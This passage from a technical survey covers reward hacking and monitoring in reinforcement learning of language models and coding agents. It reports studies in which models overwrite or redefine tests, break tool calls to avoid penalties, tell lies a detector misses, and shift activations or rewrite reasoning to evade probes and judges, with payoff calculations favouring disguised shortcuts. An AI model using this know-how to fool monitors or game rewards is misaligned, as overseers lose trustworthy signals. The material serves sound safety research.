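These figures assume that a refusal ends the attempt, but the coding agents of 2026 can continue after one. Suppose the agent gets one more try after a refusal, under the same monitor and with no penalty. An agent that starts with the open shortcut and works honestly if caught earns 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.38 = 0.44, slightly more than the 0.40 it would earn by working honestly on both tries. If it switches to the disguised shortcut after the refusal, it earns 0.75. A refusal without a penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to try the open shortcut first. With a penalty of 1 for each refusal, trying the open shortcut and then working honestly earns −0.50. Starting with the disguised shortcut and then working honestly still earns 0.59, compared with 0.35 for honest work on both tries.

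## Leaving flagged attempts out of training

In screening, the training software drops a flagged attempt from the update, so the agent learns nothing from it. This leaves the reward unchanged, so there is no penalty size to choose, but it changes how much the remaining attempts count.

### What to leave out

The simplest way to leave out a flagged attempt is to drop the whole rollout. *SimpleTIR* (2025), a method for training models that solve maths problems by writing and running code, removes a rollout from the policy update if it contains even one "void" turn, meaning a turn with neither a complete piece of code nor a final answer.

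Trainers can instead keep the rollout and mask the flagged step, so that its tokens contribute nothing to the update. They often mask tool output in the same way, because the model did not write it. Under GRPO, all the unmasked tokens still carry the rollout's advantage. Masking does little harm if the flagged step had no effect on the result, for example because the monitor blocked it, but it is a poor choice if the step earned the reward. Suppose a coding agent issues 12 commands, the seventh overwrites the tests, and the attempt passes with an advantage of +1.29. Masking the seventh command leaves the other 11 with that advantage, including the ones that located the test file and prepared the change. The update makes the agent more likely to reach the same point again, but does not discourage it from overwriting the tests when it does.

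A trainer can also hold a flagged rollout until a person clears it. Under GRPO, this delays the whole group unless the trainer updates without that rollout (a later section covers such delays).

### Whether dropped rollouts count in the average

Trainers who drop a rollout from a GRPO group still have to decide whether its reward counts towards the group's average. In the earlier group of 16 answers, six passed and ten failed. Suppose the monitor flags four of the six that passed.

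| Treatment of the four flagged answers | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Sum over the answers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Dropped, but counted in the average | +1.29 | −0.77 | −5.2 |
| Dropped and not counted | +2.24 | −0.45 | 0 |

*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a method for training research agents, drops rollouts that run out of tokens or turns before giving an answer, but still counts them in the average reward. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* why this works less well when a monitor flags cheating. Flagged rollouts tend to have high rewards, so counting them gives the remaining rollouts a negative advantage on average, which the researchers found undesirable for stable performance. They therefore left flagged rollouts out of the average reward, as Wong and colleagues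 did.

Leaving flagged attempts out of training can strengthen shortcuts that the monitor missed. In the example, it raises the advantage of each of the two remaining passes from +1.29 to +2.24. If one of them is a missed shortcut, the update reinforces it more strongly than it would have without any screening.

Screening also leaves less data to train on. If only one rollout in a group survives, or all the survivors have the same reward, each survivor's reward equals the average and its advantage is zero. Wong and colleagues note that heavy screening produces many such groups and so shrinks the effective batch. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, describes a run that stalled for this reason. A setting dropped every rollout that reached the length limit, and a large fraction of them did. The reward stopped improving, and the cause wasn't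 visible in the training loss.

### What the update favours

Let π(a) be the share of attempts of kind a, s(a) their success rate, and k(a) the chance that the monitor lets one through. If flags are independent of success, the average reward among the kept rollouts is

b = Σ π(a) k(a) s(a) / Σ π(a) k(a).

A dropped rollout contributes nothing. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, an attempt of kind a therefore has an average advantage of

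k(a) [ s(a) − b ].

The monitor appears only in the factor k(a), which is never negative, so screening can weaken the push towards a shortcut but cannot reverse it while the shortcut succeeds more often than the average kept attempt.

The table applies this to the coding task for an agent that initially makes each of the three kinds of attempt equally often. The kept rollouts have an average reward of 0.65.

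| Attempt | Share kept | Success rate | Average push with screening | Average push without a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 95% | 0.40 | −0.24 | −0.37 |
| Open shortcut | 10% | 1.00 | +0.04 | +0.23 |
| Disguised shortcut | 80% | 0.90 | +0.20 | +0.13 |

Screening removes most of the push towards the open shortcut, but training still discourages honest work. The disguised shortcut gets a stronger push than it would without a monitor, because screening has removed most of the higher-reward attempts it competed with. If detection improves to 99% recall on both shortcuts, the push towards the disguised one falls to about +0.005, which a short training run might never turn into a habit. The push is still positive, though, whereas a penalty can make it negative.

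The formula also shows what screening trains the agent to do in the long run. Weighting each push by how often the attempt occurs gives the expected update

Σ π(a) k(a) [ s(a) − b ] ∇ log π(a),

which equals the gradient of b multiplied by the share of rollouts kept. The update therefore raises the success rate among the rollouts that survive, regardless of how many survive. In the coding task, the policy with the highest value of b always takes the open shortcut. The monitor would drop 90% of its attempts, but every one that remained would have passed. Training would approach this policy very slowly, because once nearly every attempt is a disguised shortcut, the open one has an average push of only +0.01.

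### Broken tool calls in Cursor's Composer

If the agent has a fourth option that the training software always drops, that option gets a push of exactly zero. This is higher than the average push for honest attempts in the table (−0.24) and the push for a failed honest attempt (−0.65).

Cursor met this problem when it trained Composer on sessions with real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a system that turns users' reactions into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. The system originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those calls in the data as negative examples.

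The incentive to break calls is easiest to see when training compares attempts at different tasks. Suppose an agent receives equal numbers of tasks that it can solve 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, so its average reward is 0.40. Honest attempts at the two hardest kinds earn less than this on average, so training discourages them. Attempts with a broken call are left out, so training neither encourages nor discourages them. Once the agent breaks its calls on those two kinds, the average reward over the remaining tasks rises to 0.60, and the tasks it solves half the time fall below average too. If this continued, the agent would honestly attempt only the easiest tasks, and its success rate in the training data would rise from 40% to 70% without any gain in skill.

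GRPO compares attempts at the same question, so a hard question does not by itself disadvantage an honest attempt. The agent can still gain by breaking a call late in an attempt that has gone badly, because the attempt is then dropped instead of counted as a failure. In the group of 16 answers, a failure has an advantage of −0.77, and a dropped answer has none.

Cursor's fix removes the incentive in either case. If a broken call stays in the data with a reward of 0, its advantage in the four-task example is −0.40, while an honest attempt at the hardest tasks averages −0.30. The agent therefore does better by trying, even on tasks it nearly always fails.

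Composer learned to ask clarifying questions before risky edits for a similar reason. Jackson and colleagues found that nothing in the reward function reversed the incentive to ask instead of editing, and that the editing rate would have dropped steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward function. Treating every question as a negative example would not have worked, because some requests are ambiguous.

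Dropping a failed rollout is safer if the agent did not cause the failure. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026), which trains small research agents, removes failed rollouts or gives them a neutral reward if a tool timed out or a server returned an error. This rule needs care with a coding agent, which could cause a timeout by running a command that never finishes.

Filtering only the successes also closes the escape. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) generates 32 rollouts for each maths problem and trains on 16. It prefers correct rollouts with few tool errors and clean formatting, but samples the failures at random. A failed attempt full of broken tool calls is therefore as likely to enter training as any other failure. The same rule could be applied to a monitor that detects cheating, by dropping flagged rollouts only if they passed. However, the pushes in the coding example would hardly change, so training would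 still favour the disguised shortcut.

### Evidence from length limits

Jackson and colleagues give no figures for the broken calls, but developers of reasoning models have measured a very similar case. The training software cuts off these models' long chains of reasoning at a fixed length. A response that reaches the limit has no final answer and would normally earn a reward of 0. Some trainers drop such responses from training because the model might have answered correctly with more room. The limit then acts like a monitor that flags every response that reaches it, and the model can trigger it at will by writing more.

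The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares three ways of handling these responses when training a model with 7 billion parameters and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. It splits overall accuracy into two factors:

overall accuracy = share of responses within the limit × accuracy among those responses.

By the same reasoning as above, dropping the overlong responses and leaving them out of the group average should train only the second factor. Consistent with this, accuracy among the responses within the limit rose, but the share over the limit also rose steadily, and overall accuracy fell. The report describes this as a form of reward hacking. Dropping the responses but counting them in the average gave results in between. In tests with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, all three versions were equally accurate, and the one trained without dropping any responses used fewer tokens.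 The final training therefore kept the overlong responses as failures.

Other groups found more benefit in dropping responses cut off at the length limit, at least for a while. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that dropping them stabilised training while the limit was short, because there were so many that counting them as failures added a lot of noise. In the last stage, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, counting them as failures gave better results and shorter responses. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that responses grew faster as more of the overlong ones were dropped, though they grew about as fast when only 30% of the eligible ones were dropped as when all of them were. Dropping some responses under extra conditions, such as the absence of repetitive text, was more stable than dropping all or none.

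A rule that lets flagged attempts multiply without penalty is harder to justify for cheating than for long reasoning. Long reasoning is often useful, so growth in length can be worth accepting, but cheating has no such benefit.

### Training on perfectly filtered data

If the monitor in the coding task made no mistakes, the average among the kept rollouts would be 0.40, and all three kinds of attempt would have an average push of zero. Training would still reinforce successful honest solutions over failed ones, but it would not directly discourage cheating. The same is true of silent replacement by a perfect monitor.

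Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open language model, to imitate recorded attempts at computer tasks. Half of the original attempts involved cheating, and one version of the training set left all of those out. When a prompt told the model trained on that version to cheat, it did so on roughly 30% of 99 test tasks, about as often as before this training. Without that prompt, it cheated on fewer than about 5%. Training on the filtered data led the model to solve more tasks honestly but did not make it less likely to cheat on request. This was a single training run, and following such a request is arguably obedience, so the result is better evidence of what filtering leaves unchanged than of how the model would behave by default.

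A filter can also apply its definition of hacking perfectly and still let through behavior that training should not reinforce. Wong and colleagues screened with the true labels from their coding environment, and reward hacking still became widespread in four of ten runs. Their label counted an answer as a hack only if it overwrote the test function and did not also contain a correct solution. Answers that did both stayed in the data and earned the full reward, so training reinforced overwriting the tests along with writing correct code. Once the habit was common, the model also used it on problems it could not solve. Screening removed those answers from training but did not discourage them. For their later experiments, Wong and colleagues paired screening with a more sensitive monitor that also caught many of the attempted hacks but raised more false alarms.

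Azarbal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that training only on honest answers can even increase cheating. They used short programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by handling that test's input as a special case.

1. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the problems with an added instruction to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. It cheated in 28% of its answers.
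2. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining cheats. An AI judge did most of the checking, and manual inspection caught two or three cheats that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate these answers, either with the added instruction still in the prompt or without it.

Training with the instruction in place reduced cheating, but training without it made the model cheat significantly more on new problems of the same kind, even though every answer in its training data was honest. It then cheated almost as much as a model trained only on cheating answers with the instruction in place. That comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because a model trained with the instruction can learn to cheat mainly when told to.

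The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. The model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In some, it considered working around the faulty test but then wrote the correct program. Training on these texts without the instruction in the prompt taught the model to reason this way unasked. Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, but every model cheated more than it did after training with the instruction in place. The effect therefore does not depend entirely on hidden patterns that only a model of the same type would pick up.

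This experiment used imitation on a small dataset, and its effect depended on changing the prompt between generating the answers and training on them. Ordinary screening doesn't change the prompt, and Azarbal and colleagues consider it almost certain that this mechanism does not explain cheating in leading models. They have not tested whether the effect disappears when the reasoning is removed from the training data. Still, the result is a reason to have the monitor check the reasoning as well as the final answer, because the update trains the model on both. It also weakens the case for step masking, since masking a flagged command leaves the reasoning that led to it in the update.

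### The case for screening

Under a penalty, two answers with the same test result get different rewards if the monitor flags only one of them. The update then favours whatever lowers the monitor's score, even among answers that fail. Screening drops flagged answers instead of comparing them with unflagged ones, so no gradient directly targets the score. An unflagged answer that fails gets a negative advantage, which is worse than being dropped. Avoiding a flag therefore helps only an answer that also earns a high reward.

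Wong and colleagues saw this difference with probes. When they penalised flagged answers, the model's activations shifted so that the probe no longer detected the hacks. Screening caused no such shift, so the probe could still detect the kinds of hack it had detected at the start. Some runs still ended in reward hacking because the model used kinds that the probe had missed from the beginning. Screening brought no benefit when the monitor was a language model. The next section compares screening with penalties in more detail.

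Screening also does less damage than a penalty when the monitor flags a good answer by mistake. A penalty discourages the answer, while screening only leaves it out of training. In the coding example, screening loses 5% of the honest attempts and leaves the rewards of the others unchanged. The loss is more serious if the false alarms follow a pattern. For example, a monitor that always flags one legitimate style of solution prevents the agent from learning it.

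Screening still selects for cheats that the monitor misses, because they are the only cheats that training reinforces. Ward and colleagues tested this in six simple environments with a very small language model. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" to its answers about colours, and the monitor recognised all the rewarded words except "indeed". Across the six environments, models trained with screening still cheated at high rates, almost always in ways the monitor could not detect.

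Their alternative, GRAFT, trains on the flagged rollouts but confines what the model learns from them. It adds two sets of neurons to the model. Ordinary rollouts update both sets, while flagged rollouts update only one, which the researchers delete after training. Detectable cheating still receives full reward during training, so training puts less pressure on the model to find undetectable forms.

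The researchers tested GRAFT on an arithmetic puzzle in which Qwen3-8B could tamper with the test code and the monitor recognised one of three ways to cheat. With a penalty, the model gave up the detectable method and used another on about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, it used the detectable method on up to 38% of attempts during training, but after the deletion it cheated on only 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before this training began. In the simple environments, GRAFT often taught the intended task less well than a penalty did, possibly because some useful skills end up in the deleted neurons. GRAFT also fails if the model starts cheating on every attempt, because there is no honest work left to reinforce.

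## How strong the monitor's signal should be

A penalty for flagged answers gives the learning algorithm more information about the monitor than screening does. Trainers can adjust how much information it gives by changing the size of the penalty or the monitor's threshold. Cheating still gets more reward than honest work if the signal is too weak, but a signal that is too strong can make avoiding flags affect the reward more than solving the task does.

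The closest thing to a direct comparison of these choices is the study by Wong and colleagues, which covers 670 training runs.

### Three tasks with flawed rewards

The study trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, with GRPO on three tasks. Each task's reward had a flaw, and the model learned to exploit it without any prompt or earlier training that encouraged cheating.

| Task | Reward | Reward hack |
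|---|---|---|
| Solve a programming problem | 3 for passing the tests, plus 0.5 for code that compiles | Redefine the function that runs the tests |
| Answer a patient who suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time | 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Agree with the patient's wrong suggestion |
| Write a one-paragraph biography | Scores for correctness, quality and detail, with detail counted twice | Invent details |

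Each update used 16 answers to each of 16 prompts. Training lasted 400 updates, or 200 for the biographies, and the researchers repeated each setting with ten random seeds. The model answered without writing reasoning first, so the monitors had only the answer and the model's activations.

The researchers tested two kinds of realistic monitor, a probe and a judge. In the coding task, the standard probe was trained on examples of deception unrelated to programming. The standard judge was a much larger language model, Qwen3 235B, which scored each answer from 0 to 10 using a general description of reward hacking that did not mention the flaw. A run counted as a failure if hacks came to outnumber correct answers, or if the model "degenerated", meaning that its rate of correct answers fell below half of what it was before training.

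### Why accurate monitors failed

In the coding task, most runs still ended in reward hacking when the penalty equaled the reward for a correct solution. Compared with the untrained model, models trained with the judge's penalty solved only slightly more problems honestly, and those trained with the probe's penalty solved slightly fewer.

The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacks and preserved coding skill at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

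Accuracy combines recall and false alarms, so it helps to separate them. Let r be the monitor's recall, f its false positive rate, q the share of problems the model solves honestly, and w the penalty as a multiple of the reward for a correct solution. If a hack always passes the tests, honest work earns more on average when

w (r − f) > 1 − q.

The model was solving about 35% of the problems when hacking began to rise rapidly, and the standard penalty had w = 1, so r − f had to exceed 0.65.

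| Monitor in the coding task | Recall | False positive rate | r − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 |
| Judge, GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4.2% | 0.63 |
| Standard probe | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |

Only the 90% simulated monitor penalized hacking enough to make honest attempts more rewarding. With that monitor, a hack earned a reward of 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The standard probe's penalty was so small that hacking would have been more rewarding even if the model had never adapted to the probe.

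The judge's failure is harder to explain this way. It began almost at the break-even point, far ahead of the 70% simulated monitor, yet it suppressed hacking no better, probably because its errors followed a pattern. A model can learn which hacks a judge misses unless the errors are random flips. Random false alarms also slow all learning, including learning to hack, which may account for part of the simulated monitor's success.

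Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found the same distinction in a survey of 58 studies of faulty scoring programs and judges. Random errors mostly slowed learning. In one study, a model scored 72% on a maths benchmark after researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. In another, researchers planted an error that accepted any answer containing a particular word, and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a planted error worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Tolerance for random errors varies, though, and a different model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

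A monitor's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how accurate it will stay during training. The judges Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 had nearly identical error rates before training, but a model trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for one trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

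Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, saw a similar mismatch when they used small language models to check answers to maths problems. Extra training raised one checker's recall on difficult cases from 49% to 62%. But the model trained with the retrained checker reached a best average score of 55.6% on maths tests, compared with 57.3% for the model trained with the original. The extra training had made the checker more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to exploit.

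Adding more judges may not help much if they share weaknesses. In three of Wong and colleagues' training runs against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the verdicts of nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent votes.

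Wong and colleagues also found that under the judge's penalty, 29% of hacks came with a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5% without a monitor. The judge was slightly less accurate on such answers (correlation −0.03). The added explanation suggests that the model adapted to the judge, but it accounts for very little of the lost accuracy.

### Semantic and representation evasion

A model can evade a probe in two ways. In semantic evasion, it produces kinds of hacks that the probe already missed before training. In representation evasion, its internal activations change, so that the probe no longer flags text it would once have flagged.

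Wong and colleagues told these apart by feeding the same answers to the original model and the trained one. A low probe score on the original model's activations indicates semantic evasion. The difference between the two models' scores, which they call representation drift, measures representation evasion. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a drift of −0.24 means changes inside the network lowered the average score by 0.24.

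In every run with a probe penalty, the model began hacking through semantic evasion. Representation drift appeared only after hacking had become common. Someone who examined only the final model might wrongly conclude that the drift had made the hacking possible.

The drift was mostly around layer 22 of the model's 36 layers, the layer that the penalised probe read. The researchers compared this probe with others they had trained on the same data for different layers. Scores fell sharply at layer 22 and somewhat at layer 18, stayed the same at layer 9, and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. A probe that reads a different layer, and whose score isn't part of the reward, might therefore still detect hacks that the penalised probe misses.

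The training algorithm received only the penalty, with no information about how the probe computed its score, but this was enough to shift the model's representations. Wong and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who saw representations shift when the probe was part of the function that training directly optimised.

In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) rewarded models directly for evading probes. They found that probes which average over a whole answer failed, while probes that use attention or the highest score kept working. But the probe in the coding task used attention and still lost much of its accuracy, so using attention does not guarantee that a probe will resist evasion.

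A probe trained on hacks from the same task did better. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with its penalty. None of the repeated runs ended in hacking, and the average drift was zero. In seven runs with new seeds, the penalty again suppressed hacking, but the drift averaged −0.32, about the same as with the standard probe. Running training twice to get such a closely matched probe would be impractical for most developers.

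Screening prevented this drift, though it still let through hacks that the probe missed. It did not help with judges, probably because a judge reads only the text and so cannot be misled by the model's activations. With a judge, replacing a penalty with screening therefore only removes the deterrent.

### From weak signals to collapse

To compare interventions on one scale, Wong and colleagues divided the average size of the monitor's penalty by the average size of the other rewards. They measured this ratio, which they call monitor reward dominance, over the first 20 updates, before hacking emerged. They varied it in three ways:

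- The form of the intervention. A progressive penalty grows with the monitor's score, a thresholded penalty applies in full once the score passes a cut-off, and screening drops the answer.
- The weight of the penalty, at 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for a correct solution.
- The monitor's threshold. A lower threshold catches more hacks but flags more honest answers.

Stronger signals were associated with less hacking, with a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the share of runs that failed. When penalties were light or infrequent, the model learned to hack without first learning to evade the monitor, because hacking still earned a high reward despite the occasional penalty.

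Stronger signals also went with more representation drift, but this relationship was much weaker. The correlation was −0.24 (negative because drift lowers the probe's score), so signal strength accounts for only about 6% of the variation in drift. The judges' ratios all lay between 0 and 0.15, too narrow a range for a similar analysis.

These figures favour a fairly strong signal, but the heaviest setting caused some runs to collapse. When a progressive probe penalty was weighted at twice the reward for a correct solution, four of ten runs did so. A progressive penalty lowers the reward for almost every answer, and at this weight the average penalty was nearly as large as the reward for solving the problem. In a group with no correct answers, the highest reward then went to the answer with the smallest penalty, such as a one-line program that made no attempt at the problem. Training reinforced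 such answers until the model produced little else. Wong and colleagues count this as a form of evasion, partly because the drift in collapsed runs was extreme, at −0.62 on average. The car that learned not to move under a fixed takeover penalty failed in much the same way. Collapse was rare overall, occurring in 12 of all 670 runs, two of them under a different scheme for rewarding correct code.

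In one run, a sensitive probe became much worse at detecting hacks during training, although the run looked like a complete success. The model never took up hacking, and the share of flagged answers fell from about 60% to almost zero. All those flags were false alarms, and the model had stopped triggering them partly by changing its activations. The probe's recall on a fixed set of known hacks dropped from 89% to 48%, so it would have missed about half of any hacking that started later in training.

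Wong and colleagues recommend setting monitors to catch most hacks, even if this causes many false alarms, and using the most capable judge available. When the monitor is a probe, they recommend screening instead of penalising.

### Easier problems

The difficulty of the honest task had a large effect even without a monitor. Wong and colleagues made three training sets of equal size, on which the untrained model solved 20% (the standard set), 38% and 49% of the problems. All ten unmonitored runs on the standard set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easiest set. Hacking also began about 70 updates later on the easiest set, and the models that did hack there kept more of their coding skill. Easier problems also reduced hacking in monitored runs.

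GRPO's advantage formula may explain why. If a hack is the only answer in a group of 16 that passes, its advantage is +3.87. On an easier problem where seven honest answers also pass, its advantage is +1.00. The hack earns the same reward in both cases, but on the easier problem the update reinforces it about a quarter as strongly and also reinforces the honest answers.

Trainers can also use a weaker monitor when the problems are easier. In the inequality above, with w = 1, the difference between recall and false positive rate must exceed 0.80 when the model solves 20% of the problems, but only 0.51 when it solves 49%. The standard judge's difference is 0.64, which is enough only in the second case. In the running example, when a refused attempt earns −1 and nothing else, a disguised shortcut is worth 0.52 on average and an honest attempt is worth 0.95q − 0.05, so honest work is the better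 choice once the agent solves more than 60% of the problems.

To check whether the slower start only postponed hacking, Wong and colleagues extended the runs on the easiest set to 800 updates, and hacking rates barely changed. Still, more than half of these runs ended in hacking, and developers usually train on hard problems because models learn the most from them. The researchers suggest a mix that begins with easier problems, which may be a workable compromise, but they did not test a gradual increase in difficulty.

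### Results on the other two tasks

The researchers then applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds, replaced the hardest problems with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or screening with a probe.

In the medical task, the standard probe penalty did not reduce hacking. The improved version reduced it by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flaw in the reward, but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. It needed a very sensitive probe, which caught 75% of hacks in advance tests but also flagged 48% of acceptable answers. The improved judge worked equally well with no loss of accuracy.

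The biography results were more mixed. The improved judge cut hacking by 86 percentage points, while the improved probe cut it by only 9. In tests before training, the probe had caught 68% of hacks, but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Suppressing the hack also did not fully make up for the flawed reward. The share of correct facts was 23% before training. It fell to 11% without a monitor and rose to 32% with the improved judge, but reached 49% in a model trained with an unflawed reward.

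The claims for these methods have become more modest. Wong and colleagues reported in their 2026 abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, that hacking fell from between 70% and 100% to zero. In the November 2026 version, they reported that some of the interventions returned hacking to pre-training levels.

A still earlier version of the project, from December 2025, used three runs of 200 updates for each setting. A probe penalty prevented hacking in all three runs, while one of the three runs with a simulated monitor of 90% accuracy ended in hacking. In the later version, by contrast, the simulated monitors did better than the probe penalty.

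The probe's training data probably explains most of this reversal. The earlier probe was trained on hacks from the same coding task, while the later standard probe was trained on unrelated deception. When the researchers went back to training on hacks from the coding task, the penalty suppressed hacking again. The longer runs and additional seeds also gave failures more chances to appear. For example, when true labels were used for screening, the agent hacked on only 0.9% of test problems in the earlier version, but screening failed in four of ten runs in the later one.

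The earlier version also found that penalties suppressed hacking better than screening did, while screened models solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems at the same monitor accuracy. The later advice to screen when using a probe is based on measurements of representation drift. Screening protects the probe, but the advice does not mean that it deters hacking better than penalties do.

All of this evidence comes from one model with 4 billion parameters, and a larger model might adapt to a monitor in more sophisticated ways. The researchers knew each flaw in advance and could label every hack, which developers of real systems usually cannot do. The model gave a single answer to each task, and any penalty came after it had finished. It never received a refusal or a chance to try again, so the study does not show how signal strength affects coding agents that receive refusals mid-task.

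### Penalising written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor that reads this text may find a plan to cheat that the answer alone would not reveal. Penalizing the model based on the monitor's verdict could make the text less useful as evidence.

Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when its reasoning showed a plan to hack the reward. Wong and colleagues and *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) both say that the model's reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, and that such penalties can leave the hacking in place.

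*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced this result with open models, using a reward that combined success at the task with the monitor's verdict. One of its two environments had short programming problems that could be solved honestly, while in the other only hacking could earn a reward. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to hack. Probes that read the activations behind the reasoning still had high recall, even though the text now misled the monitor. This is compatible with the drift that Wong and colleagues measured, because here the probes were not part of the reward, so it gave the models no incentive to change what the probes detected.

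Hiding a model's reasoning from the monitor during training may not be enough to keep that reasoning revealing. Wong and colleagues cite work by Drori and colleagues (2026) indicating that penalties based only on a model's output can also make its reasoning less revealing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training can put pressure on the reasoning even when the reward does not depend on it directly. GRPO, for example, gives the reasoning and the answer the same advantage, so a penalty for a flagged answer also discourages the reasoning that came before it. If open discussion of a hack tends to precede flagged answers, training makes that discussion rarer.

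Trainers may be able to repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and Bakker (2026) added a later training stage that rewards a strong statistical link between a model's reasoning and its output. In three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways, this restored most or all of what a monitor could learn from the text. The method needs no labelled examples of bad behaviour. Because this stage comes later, it would not undo hacking that the model had learned while the monitor was failing.

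### When training with a detector leads to honesty

Cundy and Gleave studied a case where training against a detector sometimes worked well. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a company executive asks an assistant about recent problems with an app, and the instructions given to the assistant mention an incident that the assistant could report or deny.

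Researchers trained a lie detector on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, using 5% of the data, and then used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie that the detector caught scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2. These scores imitate a company whose ordinary reviewers prefer a pleasing lie unless the detector alerts them. They then trained a reward model on the resulting preferences and used it to train the assistant with GRPO.

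If the detector's errors were random, truthful answers should have received much more reward than lies. With recall p, the average reward for a lie is 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p, which is less than the 1 for a truthful answer whenever recall exceeds 33%. At 70% recall, the average is −0.1.

The assistant nevertheless became deceptive at recall well above 33%. Once recall fell below about 75%, the share of deceptive answers rose sharply to over 85%. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, one trained assistant lied in 93% of its answers, and with one that caught 95%, another lied in 8%. The assistants had learned to tell the lies that the detector missed, which earned a reward of 2, rather than average lies. The gap between 33% and 75% gives a rough idea of how much more recall a detector can need when its errors follow a pattern.

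Cundy and Gleave suggest that the assistants were honest at high recall because undetected lies were too rare in the labelled data for the reward model to learn to favour them. When the reward model had access to the exact reward values, the assistants generally lied more at the same recall. A larger reward model might also learn from fewer examples, so more capable systems may need higher recall.

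The amount of deception also depended on how freely the assistant could move away from a reference model during training. GRPO penalises this movement, which favoured honesty here because the reference model was mostly honest. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a weak penalty (a coefficient below 0.05) led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, and deception fell towards zero as the penalty increased. With a detector that caught 91% of lies, the coefficient made much less difference.

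Wong and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, a hundredth of Cundy and Gleave's default value. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the rewards and training setups differ, but the looser limit probably made it easier for the coding model to find new kinds of hack. A tight limit also restrains the model from learning new skills. Cundy and Gleave doubt it would be practical for leading reasoning models, whose developers tend to use ever weaker limits.

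Honesty was also much easier in the lie-detection experiment. The assistant only had to repeat information from its instructions to answer truthfully, and a truthful answer always earned the full honest reward. The coding model failed at most of its problems when it worked honestly, so it had much more to gain from a hack that the monitor missed. The lie-detection dataset did not measure how useful an answer was, so the experiment cannot show what happens when honesty makes a task harder to complete.

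The detector was also partly protected because it always read the activations of the original model, not those of the assistant in training. Representation evasion therefore could not lower its scores, and every lie that got through relied on semantic evasion. Trainers can copy this design by running a frozen copy of the original model beside the one they are training, but this takes extra computation. Wong and colleagues ran their probes on the model being trained because they expect large training runs to do the same.

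Cundy and Gleave also trained assistants with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses fixed pairs of better and worse answers instead of answers the model generates during training. These assistants lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic levels of recall, and deception rose gradually as recall fell. An assistant trained this way never tries out a lie to see whether it earns a reward, so it has little chance to learn which lies the detector misses. DPO usually produces less capable models than methods in which the model learns from its own attempts, and it cannot easily replace those methods for agents that have to discover how to solve a task.

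## Reviewing actions after they are taken

A judge that scores every answer during training has to work quickly, which limits what it can check. A slower reviewer can run extra tests on a program, compare hundreds of attempts or ask an expert, so it may catch cheats that a quick check misses. During the review, the agent may keep acting and the training software may keep updating it, so the value of a better verdict depends on when it arrives.

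### Three timings

If an action is held until the reviewer decides, it has no effect on the environment before then, and a rejection has the same effect as any other refusal. But the wait delays good actions too, so an agent with a deadline loses time on each one.

If an action runs but the training update is delayed until after the review, the review comes too late to prevent immediate damage but can still change the reward. The agent learns what it would have learned from an instant monitor with the same accuracy and penalty, provided the agent cannot affect the review in the meantime.

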